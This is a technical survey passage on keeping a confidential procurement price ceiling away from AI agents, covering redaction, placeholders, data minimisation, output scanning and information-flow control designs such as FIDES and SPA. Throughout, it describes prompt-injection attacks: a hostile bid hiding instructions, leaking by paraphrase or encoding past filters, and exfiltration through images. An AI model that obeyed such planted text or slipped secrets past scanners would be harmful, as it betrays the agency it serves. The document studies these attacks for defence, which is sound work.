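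Microsoft has reduced this problem by copying labels to new files. Since 1 July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have taken the highest label found in the data used (Kusenberg, 2026, *Copilot Created the Document*). Before then, this was not automatic, although Copilot in Word had offered a form of label inheritance since 2024. Kusenberg tested the new behaviour with an invented company acquisition, and Copilot labelled its Word report Highly Confidential without being asked to.

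Copilot also wrote in its reply that the report had kept its classification. Kusenberg points out that this is only text generated by the model, so users should check the label in the file itself.

Some kinds of output still lose their labels. Copilot can turn documents into an audio summary, which takes the strictest source label when the user saves it to OneDrive. A summary kept only in a Copilot notebook has no label, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026). Labels on a whole team or site do not pass to the items inside it. In Microsoft's example, channel messages from a Teams group labelled Confidential lose that marking when Copilot Chat summarises them.

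Taking the highest label can also classify a document too strictly. If the agent uses the ceiling file while preparing a list of delivery dates, the list may become Restricted even though it contains no prices. Somebody then has to lower the label before sending the list to a bidder. Staff who do this every day may stop checking whether the label was right.

### Records that are sensitive only in combination

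Some secrets are not in any single record. Suppose one Internal document gives the agency's digitisation budget as $620,000, and another states that $140,000 of it is for new computers and the rest is the most the agency will pay for scanning. Neither document gives the scanning limit, but subtracting the second figure from the first shows that it is $480,000.

An access filter checks each document separately, so it would admit both for the clerk. Taking the highest label would not help, because the highest label among two Internal documents is Internal. The combination should have a higher level than either part:

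$$L(\{r_1,r_2\})>\max\big(L(r_1),L(r_2)\big)$$

People could always work out secrets this way, but they had to find the right documents and notice the connection. An agent makes this easier because it can search thousands of records and combine what it finds. The company behind Bid D could ask for the most the agency can afford to pay without knowing that the budget documents exist, and the agent might find them and work out the figure.

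The agency could label both documents Restricted, but the clerk may need the budget for ordinary work. The agency could instead let an agent read either document but not both in the same session. But someone would first have to notice that the two documents together reveal the ceiling, and a store of 10,000 records contains almost 50 million pairs. Even then, the agent could save a figure from one document in its notes and read the other in a later session.

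## What does redaction protect, and what does it miss?

Redaction removes or replaces only the sensitive passages in a document, while an access filter keeps or removes the whole document. Redaction therefore suits documents that people need for other reasons. If the agency blacks out the ceiling in the minutes of a budget meeting, the clerk's agent can still use the minutes to answer a question about the schedule.

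Like an access filter, redaction can protect the ceiling even if the model obeys a hostile document, because the model cannot reveal a value it never received and cannot infer. But the software must find every mention of the ceiling, and the remaining text must not imply it.

### Where to redact

Software can redact text at four points between the document store and the outside world.

| Point | What the software edits | Main weakness |
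|---|---|---|
| At indexing | The searchable copy of each document | Everyone gets the same redacted copy, including people entitled to the original |
| At retrieval | The passages that a search returns | Text can enter the context by other routes, such as the user's request |
| Before the model reads | The whole context, including requests and tool results | The model may need what the software removes |
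| Before output leaves | Answers, emails and other output | The model has already read the original |

Redacting documents at indexing can also disrupt search. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) suggests that heavy rewriting changes a document's meaning enough to affect which documents a search returns.

*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) redacts passages when they are retrieved. Administrators write rules in ordinary language, such as one to hide patients' names. A separate model applies the relevant rules to the retrieved passages before they reach the answering model. The redacting model never receives the user's question, so a hostile user cannot use the question to make it ignore a rule. Because redaction happens at retrieval, administrators can also change the rules without processing every document again.

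The design assumes that the stored documents are trustworthy, which is not true of the procurement agency's store. The redacting model would have to read Bid D, which could contain instructions for that model too. The agency could limit the damage by redacting each document in a separate run, so that Bid D could not affect how the model redacts the minutes.

In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared redaction at the earliest and latest points in the pipeline. They deleted names, dates and similar details either from the source documents or from the finished answers. They used 800 news articles, company emails and court cases, and asked GPT-4o mini to summarise each document and list its private details. The same model scored the leakage from 0 to 100.

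| Material | Leakage after redacting documents | Leakage after redacting answers |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 8 | 23 |
| Company emails | 31 | 38 |
| Court cases | 40 | 57 |

Early redaction leaked less than redacting the answers, but its summaries shared far less wording with summaries of the original documents. Bodea and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness. It may be mostly a change of wording, since a measure of similarity in meaning differed little between the two methods. When they replaced the details with invented ones instead of deleting them, redacting the answers leaked less than early redaction in all three collections.

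These tests did not include attacks. A hostile document makes late redaction riskier because an agent may send a web request before it writes an answer for the software to redact.

### Finding the sensitive passages

The oldest redaction method searches for patterns, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in an American Social Security number. Entity recognition uses a trained model to label names, places and organisations from their context. More recently, *PRvL* (2025) and other work have used large language models, which can follow a written instruction such as "remove anything that indicates what the agency is willing to pay".

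Pattern matching is fast but misses personal details that have no fixed form. In a test on 100 documents, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that patterns and a list of known names caught 800 of 900 personal details in a fraction of a millisecond per document. All 100 misses were names of people given as references, which were not on the list. Three designs that added a trained model caught all 900, though they needed a list of exceptions to avoid redacting terms such as "pallet jack".

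Results on other material are much less consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four common tools on 1,773 scanned documents. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, while Microsoft's Azure service found only 70%. None of the tools could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information the researchers had marked.

Presidio did far worse in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, where it found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tool's success with one kind of secret is therefore a poor guide to its success with another. Language models have weaknesses too. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), one missed 22.3% of people's names in text unlike its usual material, even under lenient scoring.

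Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, measured whether any mention survives redaction, which is what matters most for a secret. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with names and mentions of race removed. Walia and colleagues developed bc2, a tool built on GPT-4.1 to redact these reports, and compared it with other tools on 1,067 reports.

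| Method | Reports with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| First version of bc2 | 11.1% |
| Improved version of bc2 | 2.1% |

The last figure may be too favourable, because the team found and fixed the tool's errors on the same reports. The improvement still shows the value of testing on real documents, since the first version missed abbreviations such as "W/F", which combine race and gender.

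Redaction tools can also remove too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that, in one set of transcripts, Presidio had missed 159 names and harmless text had been removed. The procurement agency could hide the ceiling by masking every dollar amount, but that would hide the bids too.

### One missed mention is enough

Recall is the share of sensitive items that a tool finds. If a tool catches each mention with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* mentions is

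$$r^n$$

Suppose the ceiling appears 20 times in the agency's files and the tool catches each mention with probability 0.99. It catches all of them with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so at least one mention remains in nearly one case in five.

| Recall per mention | 5 mentions | 20 mentions | 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

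To have a 99% chance of catching all 20, the tool would need a recall of about 99.95%.

However, errors are rarely independent. If all 20 mentions are written the same way, the tool will probably catch all or none of them, and the chance of complete redaction is closer to 99%. Software can also store a value it has found and remove every later copy, as bc2 does with names. This helps less when people write the same figure as "$480,000", "480k" and "just under half a million".

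Scans add another source of error because software must read the page before redacting it. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested 14 systems on 500 pages of business documents. The pages contained an average of 8.6 critical identifiers, such as names, addresses and customer numbers. Even the best systems failed on at least one critical identifier on 96.8% of the pages that had any.

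That figure probably overstates how much a reader could still see. A system succeeded only if its box closely matched the correct one and it labeled the type of information, so a box that was much too large counted as a failure even though it would have hidden the text. When GPT-5.5 with a zoom tool was scored on its boxes alone, 98.9% of the identifiers it failed on were at least partly overlapped by a box. A firmer result is that Amazon's text-recognition software misread or missed 14.6% of the critical identifiers, so a detector working from its output had little chance of finding them.

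### Placeholders

Software can replace a sensitive value with a placeholder, such as PRICE_6, and keep a table of the real values outside the model. The model uses the placeholder in its answer or tool call, and the software then puts the real value back. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database without passing them through the model.

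In *PromptGraph* (2026), the software replaces a placeholder with the original value only if the placeholder matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks. If the model alters or invents a placeholder, the software leaves it as it is.

Some designs use realistic substitutes instead of visible placeholders. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026) describes software that swaps names in both the question and the retrieved documents, then reverses the swap in the answer. Substitutes may make the original values harder to guess. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 100 queries, a language model guessed 1.53% of the values behind placeholders and none of those behind substitutes. Both rates are low, and the trial was too small to show that substitutes are completely safe.

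Many of these systems serve a purpose other than protecting the ceiling. *SlotGuard* (2026), for instance, hides local secrets from the model provider. It even replaces file paths, since a name like "layoff_bob.pdf" can itself be secret. It restores the original values before the agent acts on the model's response.

Restoring the placeholders can cause a leak when one of the documents is hostile. Suppose the model sees the ceiling only as PRICE_6, and the instructions in Bid D lead it to write "PRICE_6" in an email to the bidder. If the software restores placeholders in every outgoing message, it will insert $480,000. PromptGraph's checks for altered or invented placeholders would not prevent this, because the placeholder is genuine. The software also has to check whether the recipient is allowed to have the value.

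A model cannot compare $430,000 with the placeholder PRICE_6, so a separate program would have to make the comparison and report to the model only whether each bid is within the ceiling. Someone must also decide which price to compare, since Bid B may quote its price without tax. If the model supplies the prices, hostile instructions could make it test invented ones until it closes in on the ceiling, so the program should allow only one comparison per bid.

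Substitutes can sometimes preserve the arithmetic. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts dates by a secret number of days, so the model can still calculate with them and the software can shift the result back. The agency could similarly add a secret $135,000 to every price. The ceiling would become $615,000 and Bid D $565,000, and the model could still compare them correctly. The shifted ceiling alone would be of little use to the bidder. But if the agent leaked both shifted figures, or just the $50,000 difference between them, the bidder could add the difference to its real price and recover the ceiling.

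### Giving the agent only what the task needs

Redaction often starts from a list of what is sensitive, whereas data minimisation removes whatever the agent doesn't need for its task. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of data minimisation in *AirGapAgent*, for agents that deal with outsiders on a person's behalf.

In their design, one model reads the user's task and personal data before the agent contacts anybody, and selects what is appropriate to share. A second model talks to the outsider and has access only to that selection. The outsider may deceive the second model but cannot influence what the first one selected. If the outsider asks for more, the user decides whether to share it.

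Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent with invented people and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The attacker asked for private details and made up a reason for the agent to reveal them. An ordinary agent using Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of the private details against plain questions but only 45.2% against these attacks. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% against plain questions and 96.7% against the attacks. But it correctly shared only 88.7% of the details the task called for, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

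Protection depends on how well the first model understands the task. When the researchers told it only the general area, such as recommendations, instead of the specific task, average protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The second model could also guess some withheld details from the ones it received. The first model withheld people's gender 73% of the time when it was private, but the second model refused only 39% of open-ended questions about it, and a name or email address often suggests the answer. The score counted anything except a refusal as a failure, so some of the guesses may have been wrong.

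In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how much data a model needs. They started with heavily redacted versions of real requests and restored details until the answer was good enough. On open-ended requests to GPT-5, they could remove 85.7% of the sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer. With a very small Qwen model, they could remove only 19.3%.

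The search worked by running the model repeatedly and checking its answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict what they would need, the models usually kept too much. A system like AirGapAgent has to make the same kind of prediction, so it will probably expose more than necessary.

*Minim* (2026) applies the idea to agents that browse the web. It scores each part of a page for sensitivity and usefulness to the task, then decides what the agent may see. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences of this kind and criticises them as coarse because they do not closely track how an agent uses the private data it receives.

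Redaction need not make an agent much less useful if the task doesn't depend on the removed details. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts scored about as well as the originals on the tasks tested. The officer's task, however, depends on the ceiling. A perfect minimiser would remove other tenders and old contracts from the agent's context but keep both the ceiling and Bid D.

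### What the remaining text gives away

A redaction tool that labels words by type will miss information that is sensitive only in context. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a land plot's dimensions, which become sensitive when the text also gives its location or mentions a contract. *RedactionBench* (2026) likewise treats sensitivity as depending on context rather than the type of information.

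The minutes might record that the agency "will not go more than a fifth above last year's price". If the agency published last year's price of $400,000, a reader can work out that the ceiling is $480,000, even though the sentence doesn't state it. A language model given a well-written redaction rule might catch the sentence, but a search for dollar amounts would miss it.

People can also be identified from details that redaction tools leave in. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the names, and told language models, most of which could search the web, to identify the person. They then used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities in 143 interviews and compared 12 model set-ups. Average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and in 85.3% of the masked interviews at least one set-up still identified the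 person. A job, a project and a period of time could together be enough to identify someone.

These rates are high partly because Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one set-up had already solved, and because the people had all talked about themselves on Reddit. Still, withdrawing web search would not remove the risk, since three models identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 people without it. Replacing the details with plausible false ones worked better than masking, cutting average accuracy to 34.2%, but it also made the interviews inaccurate.

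Zhou and colleagues' results were more reassuring. Their attackers, two older models, recovered at most 7.7% of redacted passages in any of four collections, but they had to restore the exact words from the text alone. Wen and Li's attackers only had to name the person and could usually look for more evidence. An agent in a document store is closer to Wen and Li's attackers, because it can search other records for whatever the redaction removed.

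Redaction that follows the rules exactly can still leave clues. Walia and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could tell reports about non-White suspects from reports about White suspects in the same county. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.821 with all the information and 0.702 without the information that California's rules require offices to remove. Also removing locations and further physical details lowered the score to 0.627. The rules did not cover some of the most informative clues.

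### Scanning what goes out

When the agent has to read the ceiling, the agency can still scan the agent's messages and remove the figure before sending them. This takes little effort and stops exact copies, including those the agent adds by mistake. The scanner has to apply different rules to different recipients, since the officer may see the ceiling in a report but a bidder may not see it in an email.

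Redaction also has to catch the secret in every form and on every channel. EchoLeak succeeded partly because Microsoft's software removed links written in one notation but not in another. In the Framing Gap study, encoding the secret defeated a simple filter about half the time. gpt-4o encoded the secret correctly every time in five of six formats.

An agent can leak the ceiling without using a code. It could tell the company behind Bid D that its offer is "about a tenth below the limit", from which the company could work out that the ceiling is near $478,000. A scanner that looks for "480,000", "480k" and the same number in words would find nothing in that sentence. A language model would recognise more paraphrases, but it would have to know the ceiling and read text that the bidder may have influenced. An agent can also disclose a fact by leaving something out, in which case the message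 contains no passage to redact.

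## Can tracking information flow outside the model prevent leaks?

A scanner looking for a confidential price ceiling can miss an email that calls a bid "about a tenth below the limit", because the email doesn't contain the figure. Information flow control can stop this email because it tracks which data the agent has read, regardless of the email's wording. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, copies the labels to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks them before a tool sends anything out. If the price ceiling was in the agent's context when it wrote the email, the email has the same restrictions as the ceiling.

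Dorothy Denning set out the theory of information flow tracking in 1976 for ordinary computer programs. When applied to an agent, tracking software usually treats everything in the context as having influenced the output. This cautious approach blocks many harmless actions.

### Confidentiality and integrity labels

A confidentiality label records who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy. The access filters described earlier used only confidentiality labels, so they treated Bid D like any memo from the agency's own staff.

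| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | Anyone | Trusted |
| Price ceiling | Officer, finance | Trusted |
| Bid A | Officer, finance, Bidder A | Untrusted |
| Bid D | Officer, finance, Bidder D | Untrusted |
| Public web page | Anyone | Untrusted |

Labels can be ranked by how restrictive they are, but not every pair can be. Removing a permitted reader makes a label more restrictive, and untrusted is more restrictive than trusted because the agent may do less with untrusted data. The labels on Bid A and Bid D can't be ranked because each permits a reader that the other doesn't.

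When the agent derives a text from two sources, the software gives it the join of their labels. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The new text is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If *R*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then for a text *z* derived from *x* and *y*

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

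For a text derived from the ceiling and Bid D, this gives

$$\{\text{officer, finance}\}\cap\{\text{officer, finance, Bidder D}\}=\{\text{officer, finance}\}$$

The software allows a message only if all its recipients are in the resulting set. Bidder D is not in the set, so the software blocks any email to that company. This rule serves the same purpose as the Bell-LaPadula write rule, but it uses named readers instead of levels and categories.

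Tracking information flow also helps protect secrets that no single record contains. Only staff may read the two Internal budget documents that together reveal the ceiling, and the same restriction applies to anything the agent derives from them. The agent therefore could not email the figure to a bidder, though the clerk could still work it out.

### The labelled loop in FIDES

In May 2025 a team at Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, presented an agent design called FIDES. It adds labels to the usual loop of model and tools:

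1. The software labels the user's request, by default as trusted and public.
2. The model reads the context and writes a tool call.
3. A policy engine, which is an ordinary program, compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the rules for that tool. If the call breaks a rule, the tool does not run.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs and returns data with labels, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
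5. The software adds the data to the context and joins its label to the context's label. The loop returns to step 2, and later calls inherit the stricter label.

The policy engine checks only labels, so the instructions in Bid D cannot override it even if the model follows them. But the labels must be correct. If the officer typed the $480,000 figure into the request instead of letting the agent retrieve it, it would get the default label, public.

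Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The second permits data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can observe the channel is allowed to read the data. The table shows how each policy applies to an email to Bidder D.

| What the agent has read | Trusted-context policy | Permitted-reader policy |
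|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | Allows the email | Allows the email |
| Bid D | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Price ceiling | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Bid D and the ceiling | Blocks it | Blocks it |

With only the permitted-reader policy in place, Bid D can still take control of the agent. It could make the agent delete a file or send Bidder D a misleading message, but it could not make the agent email the ceiling to anyone outside the permitted group.

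With the trusted-context policy alone, planted text cannot trigger an email, but the agent can still send the ceiling by mistake. Costa and colleagues assume that a release decided in a trusted context is intentional, so they treat it as declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of restricted information. This assumes too much, because an officer who tells the agent to give Bidder A "whatever it needs" has not approved the release of the ceiling.

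In the tests of FIDES, an email had to satisfy only one of the two policies. A procurement agency would do better to require both and have the officer approve any exception.

By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not the agent's final answer, which it treats as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in such an answer. Costa and colleagues note that the policy engine can check answers as well, and an agency whose chat window loads outside images would need it to.

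### Hidden values and a separate reader

Under the trusted-context policy, an agent running the basic loop can no longer email anyone once it has read a single bid. FIDES is therefore designed to keep untrusted text out of the context. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can put that name into a later tool call, and the software fills in the value after the model has chosen the call.

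This resembles the placeholders used in redaction, except that the stored value keeps its label. If the model put a variable containing the ceiling into an email to Bidder D, the permitted-reader policy would block the email.

The software can also hide part of a result. For a list of emails, it might show the model the dates and replace the subject lines and message text with variables. In the published tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data, so a confidential but trusted record such as the ceiling would have entered the context in full.

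When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES uses a second model with no tools, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. The main model, called the planner, uses the second model to summarise Bid D. The software stores the summary in another variable, still labelled untrusted, and the planner can place it in the officer's report without seeing it. Instructions in the bid could make the summary false or flattering, but the second model cannot send an email.

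When the planner needs information from the text to choose its next step, FIDES can limit the reader's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software enforces this limit while the model generates the answer, so the reader cannot return a sentence. The label includes the type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no even if it rejects untrusted prose.

For example, the planner could ask whether Bid B refers to an annex and retrieve the annex if the answer is yes. A hostile bidder could make that answer wrong, but could not use it to deliver new instructions. If the planner needs more than a fixed answer, it can open the variable and read all of it. The context then becomes untrusted, and the policies restrict what the agent does next.

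This design would work for much of the bid comparison. The reader could extract each price as a number, an ordinary program could compare the numbers with the ceiling, and the officer could receive the results in a table. The planner would never read the bids. But if the officer also wanted the bids ranked on quality, the reader would have to judge their prose, and Bid D could influence that judgement.

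### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They planted instructions in the data the agent would read, using an attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. The table shows how many injections succeeded against agents built on GPT-4o.

| Design | Policies off | Policies on |
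|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Variables only, which the agent can never open | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's introduction, every design allowed attacks with the policies off, but the results show that the strictest design did not. An agent that never reads untrusted text is safe from it without any policy, though such an agent can do less. The policies matter for agents that can read untrusted text, including any agent that opens Bid D.

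The zeros exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks, including three against FIDES with the policies on. Costa and colleagues checked these cases by hand. In some, the policy engine blocked the tool call, but AgentDojo still counted the attempt. In others, the policies allowed the action because it leaked nothing, such as adding a calendar event with no participants.

The FIDES evaluation also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, for instance by inserting praise for a hotel. FIDES does not try to prevent these. An instruction hidden in Bid D could therefore make the agent recommend that bid in the officer's report without breaking either policy, which would harm the tender even if the ceiling stayed secret.

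The zeros follow largely from the design, since the policy engine blocks any call that breaks a rule, whatever the model outputs. The tests show that the software worked and that the rules covered this benchmark's attacks, but they do not rule out other leaks. In particular, FIDES does not prevent implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals a secret.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same policies with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The drop in task completion looks much larger when FIDES is compared with an unprotected agent. The figures below are simple averages over the four environments, without attacks.

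| Design | Policies | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Basic agent | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the policies, but its completion rate is still lower than that of an agent with no protection, by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

Some tasks failed because the policies worked as intended. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. The file was untrusted and the payment was consequential, so the policy engine blocked the payment. Even a better model could not complete these tasks unless the rules changed or a person approved the action.

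Other failures came from GPT-4o itself, which confused variable names, made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted data into the context, and used the separate reader inconsistently. In the travel environment, where the policies allowed most actions, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 73% for the basic agent under the same policies. With o1, FIDES completed 68%.

OpenAI released both models in 2024, so models from late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The tests also left out the fixed answer types, which might have helped with tasks where the next step depends on untrusted text. However, Costa and colleagues wrote FIDES's instructions while working with the office tasks, which may have raised its score on them.

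### Approvals and endorsement

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies made information flow control look worse than it is. They compared a protected agent that received no user approvals with an unprotected agent that took consequential actions freely, as if the user had approved them all. Many commercial agents instead stop and ask the user before taking such actions.

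Kolluri and colleagues instead count how many approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks. An agent with labels needs approval only for actions that break a policy. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The tests included no attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve each blocked action in a successful run. The tests therefore measured how often an agent interrupts people, but not how well people judge its requests.

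Prudentia asks the user for fewer approvals, partly by letting them endorse untrusted data, which marks it as trusted. If an honest email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Endorsing a bid would be dangerous. Bid D may hide its instructions in white text, so the officer could easily endorse it without seeing them. The agent would then treat the instructions as trusted. Prudentia, like FIDES in its tests, lets data leave if either policy is satisfied, so the agent could email the ceiling to Bidder D without asking again.

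Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent shortcut for confidentiality, in which a single approval would lower a secret's label for the rest of the task. They argue that the user should approve each release separately because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation. Separate approval is clearly the better choice for the ceiling.

### Label creep

Labels become more restrictive as an agent works, and the basic method never relaxes them. Suppose the agent reads the ceiling in the morning, and in the afternoon the officer asks it to tell Bidder C that its bid has arrived. The permitted-reader policy blocks this harmless email because the ceiling is still in the context. This is label creep, in which one restricted document restricts most of what the agent does afterwards.

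The restriction can outlast the session. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that joins the labels of everything a command reads and stores the result on every file the command creates or changes. A later command that reads one of those files inherits the label. An agent therefore can't remove the restriction on the ceiling by copying it into its notes, but after a few weeks it might be unable to use many of its working files when writing to a bidder.

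One response is to label smaller pieces of data. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares a single label for a whole session with a separate label for each item in the agent's memory. A single label accounts for every source but is impractical for agents that work interactively with people. Separate labels are more useful, but the software must identify which sources each item came from. An attacker can write text that hides where an item came from, so the item may get too lenient a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each source, though these estimates can be wrong.

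Splitting the work among several agents also helps. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through teams of agents connected in different ways. They used thousands of randomly generated tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, and no language model. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

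Labels spread least when agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication. Using more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also reduced the spread.

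The procurement agency could apply this by having one agent compare prices and another write to bidders. But no arrangement that Gregory and colleagues tried reliably prevented the loss. If the second agent needs to know which bidders passed the comparison, that information carries the ceiling's label. Somebody then has to declassify it, for instance by approving an email that invites two bidders to negotiate.

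The simulation probably exaggerates the harm in one respect, because a policy would not block every call made under a sensitive label. In the example, the agent can still read bids and write to the officer under the strictest label.

### SPA: checking the whole plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids a single label for the whole context by having the planner finish before any tool runs. The planner sees the officer's request and a list of tools, and writes a complete program in a small language. The program can call tools, have an isolated reader interpret text, repeat steps, choose between branches, retrieve stored results and display an answer.

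A checker then works out the label of every value the program will produce. If any tool call would break a policy, the checker rejects the whole plan. Otherwise, the software runs the plan exactly as written. The planner never sees the results, so nothing in Bid D can change the plan.

Each value has its own label, so the ceiling restricts only the steps that depend on it. One plan could compare the bids with the ceiling and also send every bidder a standard receipt. The checker also tracks branches, so it would reject a plan that emailed only the bidders below the ceiling, because it would treat those emails as derived from the ceiling.

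SPA can also reuse results from earlier requests. It stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description. If the agent saved the details of a hostile invoice on Monday, they would still be labeled untrusted when the user asked the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Fixing the agent's plan, without label checks, stopped all but four of 949 attacks, and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding label checks stopped the remaining four attacks but cut task completion to 29.0%.

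The checks still have some value, because a fixed plan can put an attacker's bank account into a payment, and AgentDojo contains few attacks of this kind. But the checker rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. Finer labels did not remove that conflict, which comes from the tasks.

Girrens and Wang then split each of the same tasks into several requests, so that later steps needed earlier results. Label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. The benchmark scored 0.2% of attacks (two runs) as successful, although the checker had rejected the plan in both.

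The planner also writes the plan only once. If Bid B quoted its price in another currency and the plan had no step for this, the agent could not add one. The officer would have to notice the problem and make a new request.

### SafeFlow: following risky paths

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) deals with leaks by teams of agents in which no single step looks harmful. One agent might read a secret, another rewrite it and a third email it. SafeFlow tracks these steps across the team and blocks particular combinations, such as a path from sensitive data to an unauthorised outside recipient. It therefore restricts much less ordinary work than a rule that covers everything in the context.

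Unlike FIDES and SPA, it uses a language model to assign the labels. The model chooses from a fixed list of seven, which cover sensitive data, login credentials, attempts to override instructions, and risky actions such as sending data outside. The software attaches the labels to every later message and handover between agents. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path against fixed rules, and releases one only if the task requires it and the target is authorised.

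In the main tests, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate across four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from about 95% to 91%. When attackers hid the signs that SafeFlow checks for, split the work differently, or disguised the tools and targets, 22.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 85.9% without a defence.

The rules are fixed, but they can give the wrong result if a label is wrong. If the model fails to mark the ceiling as sensitive, the rules won't flag any path from it as risky. Text in a retrieved document can also mislead the model. False claims of authorisation raised the attack success rate only modestly, from 12.7% to 15.4%, but a bidder could easily add one to a bid.

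| | FIDES | SPA | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what assigns labels | Developers | Whoever deploys the agent | A language model |
| When the check happens | Before each tool call | Before any tool runs | Before each irreversible action |
| Successful attacks | 0 on AgentDojo | 0 of 949 on AgentDojo | 12.7% on four other benchmarks |
| Tasks completed with the defence | 50% with GPT-4o, 61% with o1 | 29.0% | About 91% |
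| Tasks completed without it | 84% | 53.0%, with fixed plans only | About 95% |

SafeFlow's higher completion rate is not evidence that it would do better on SPA's tasks, because the benchmarks and models differ and many of the attacks SafeFlow was tested on were harmful requests from the user, whereas FIDES and SPA assume an honest user. When the secret is a price ceiling, it matters more that a label set by a developer does not depend on a model recognising the secret.

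### Who writes the labels and policies

At the procurement agency, labels would have to come from the document store, and any errors in them would carry over into the policy engine. Costa and colleagues inferred who was permitted to read each email from its sender and recipients, which is convenient but misses anyone who received it by other means.

Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool. Girrens and Wang count these policies among the parts of the system that must be correct, since a bad one can block safe work or allow a leak. Writing these policies is specialised work because the writer has to know everything a tool can reveal. A policy for a web search tool, for instance, has to treat the query as outgoing data.

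Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Each new tool adds work for developers, who have to define the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from the inputs to the results, and write or choose a policy.

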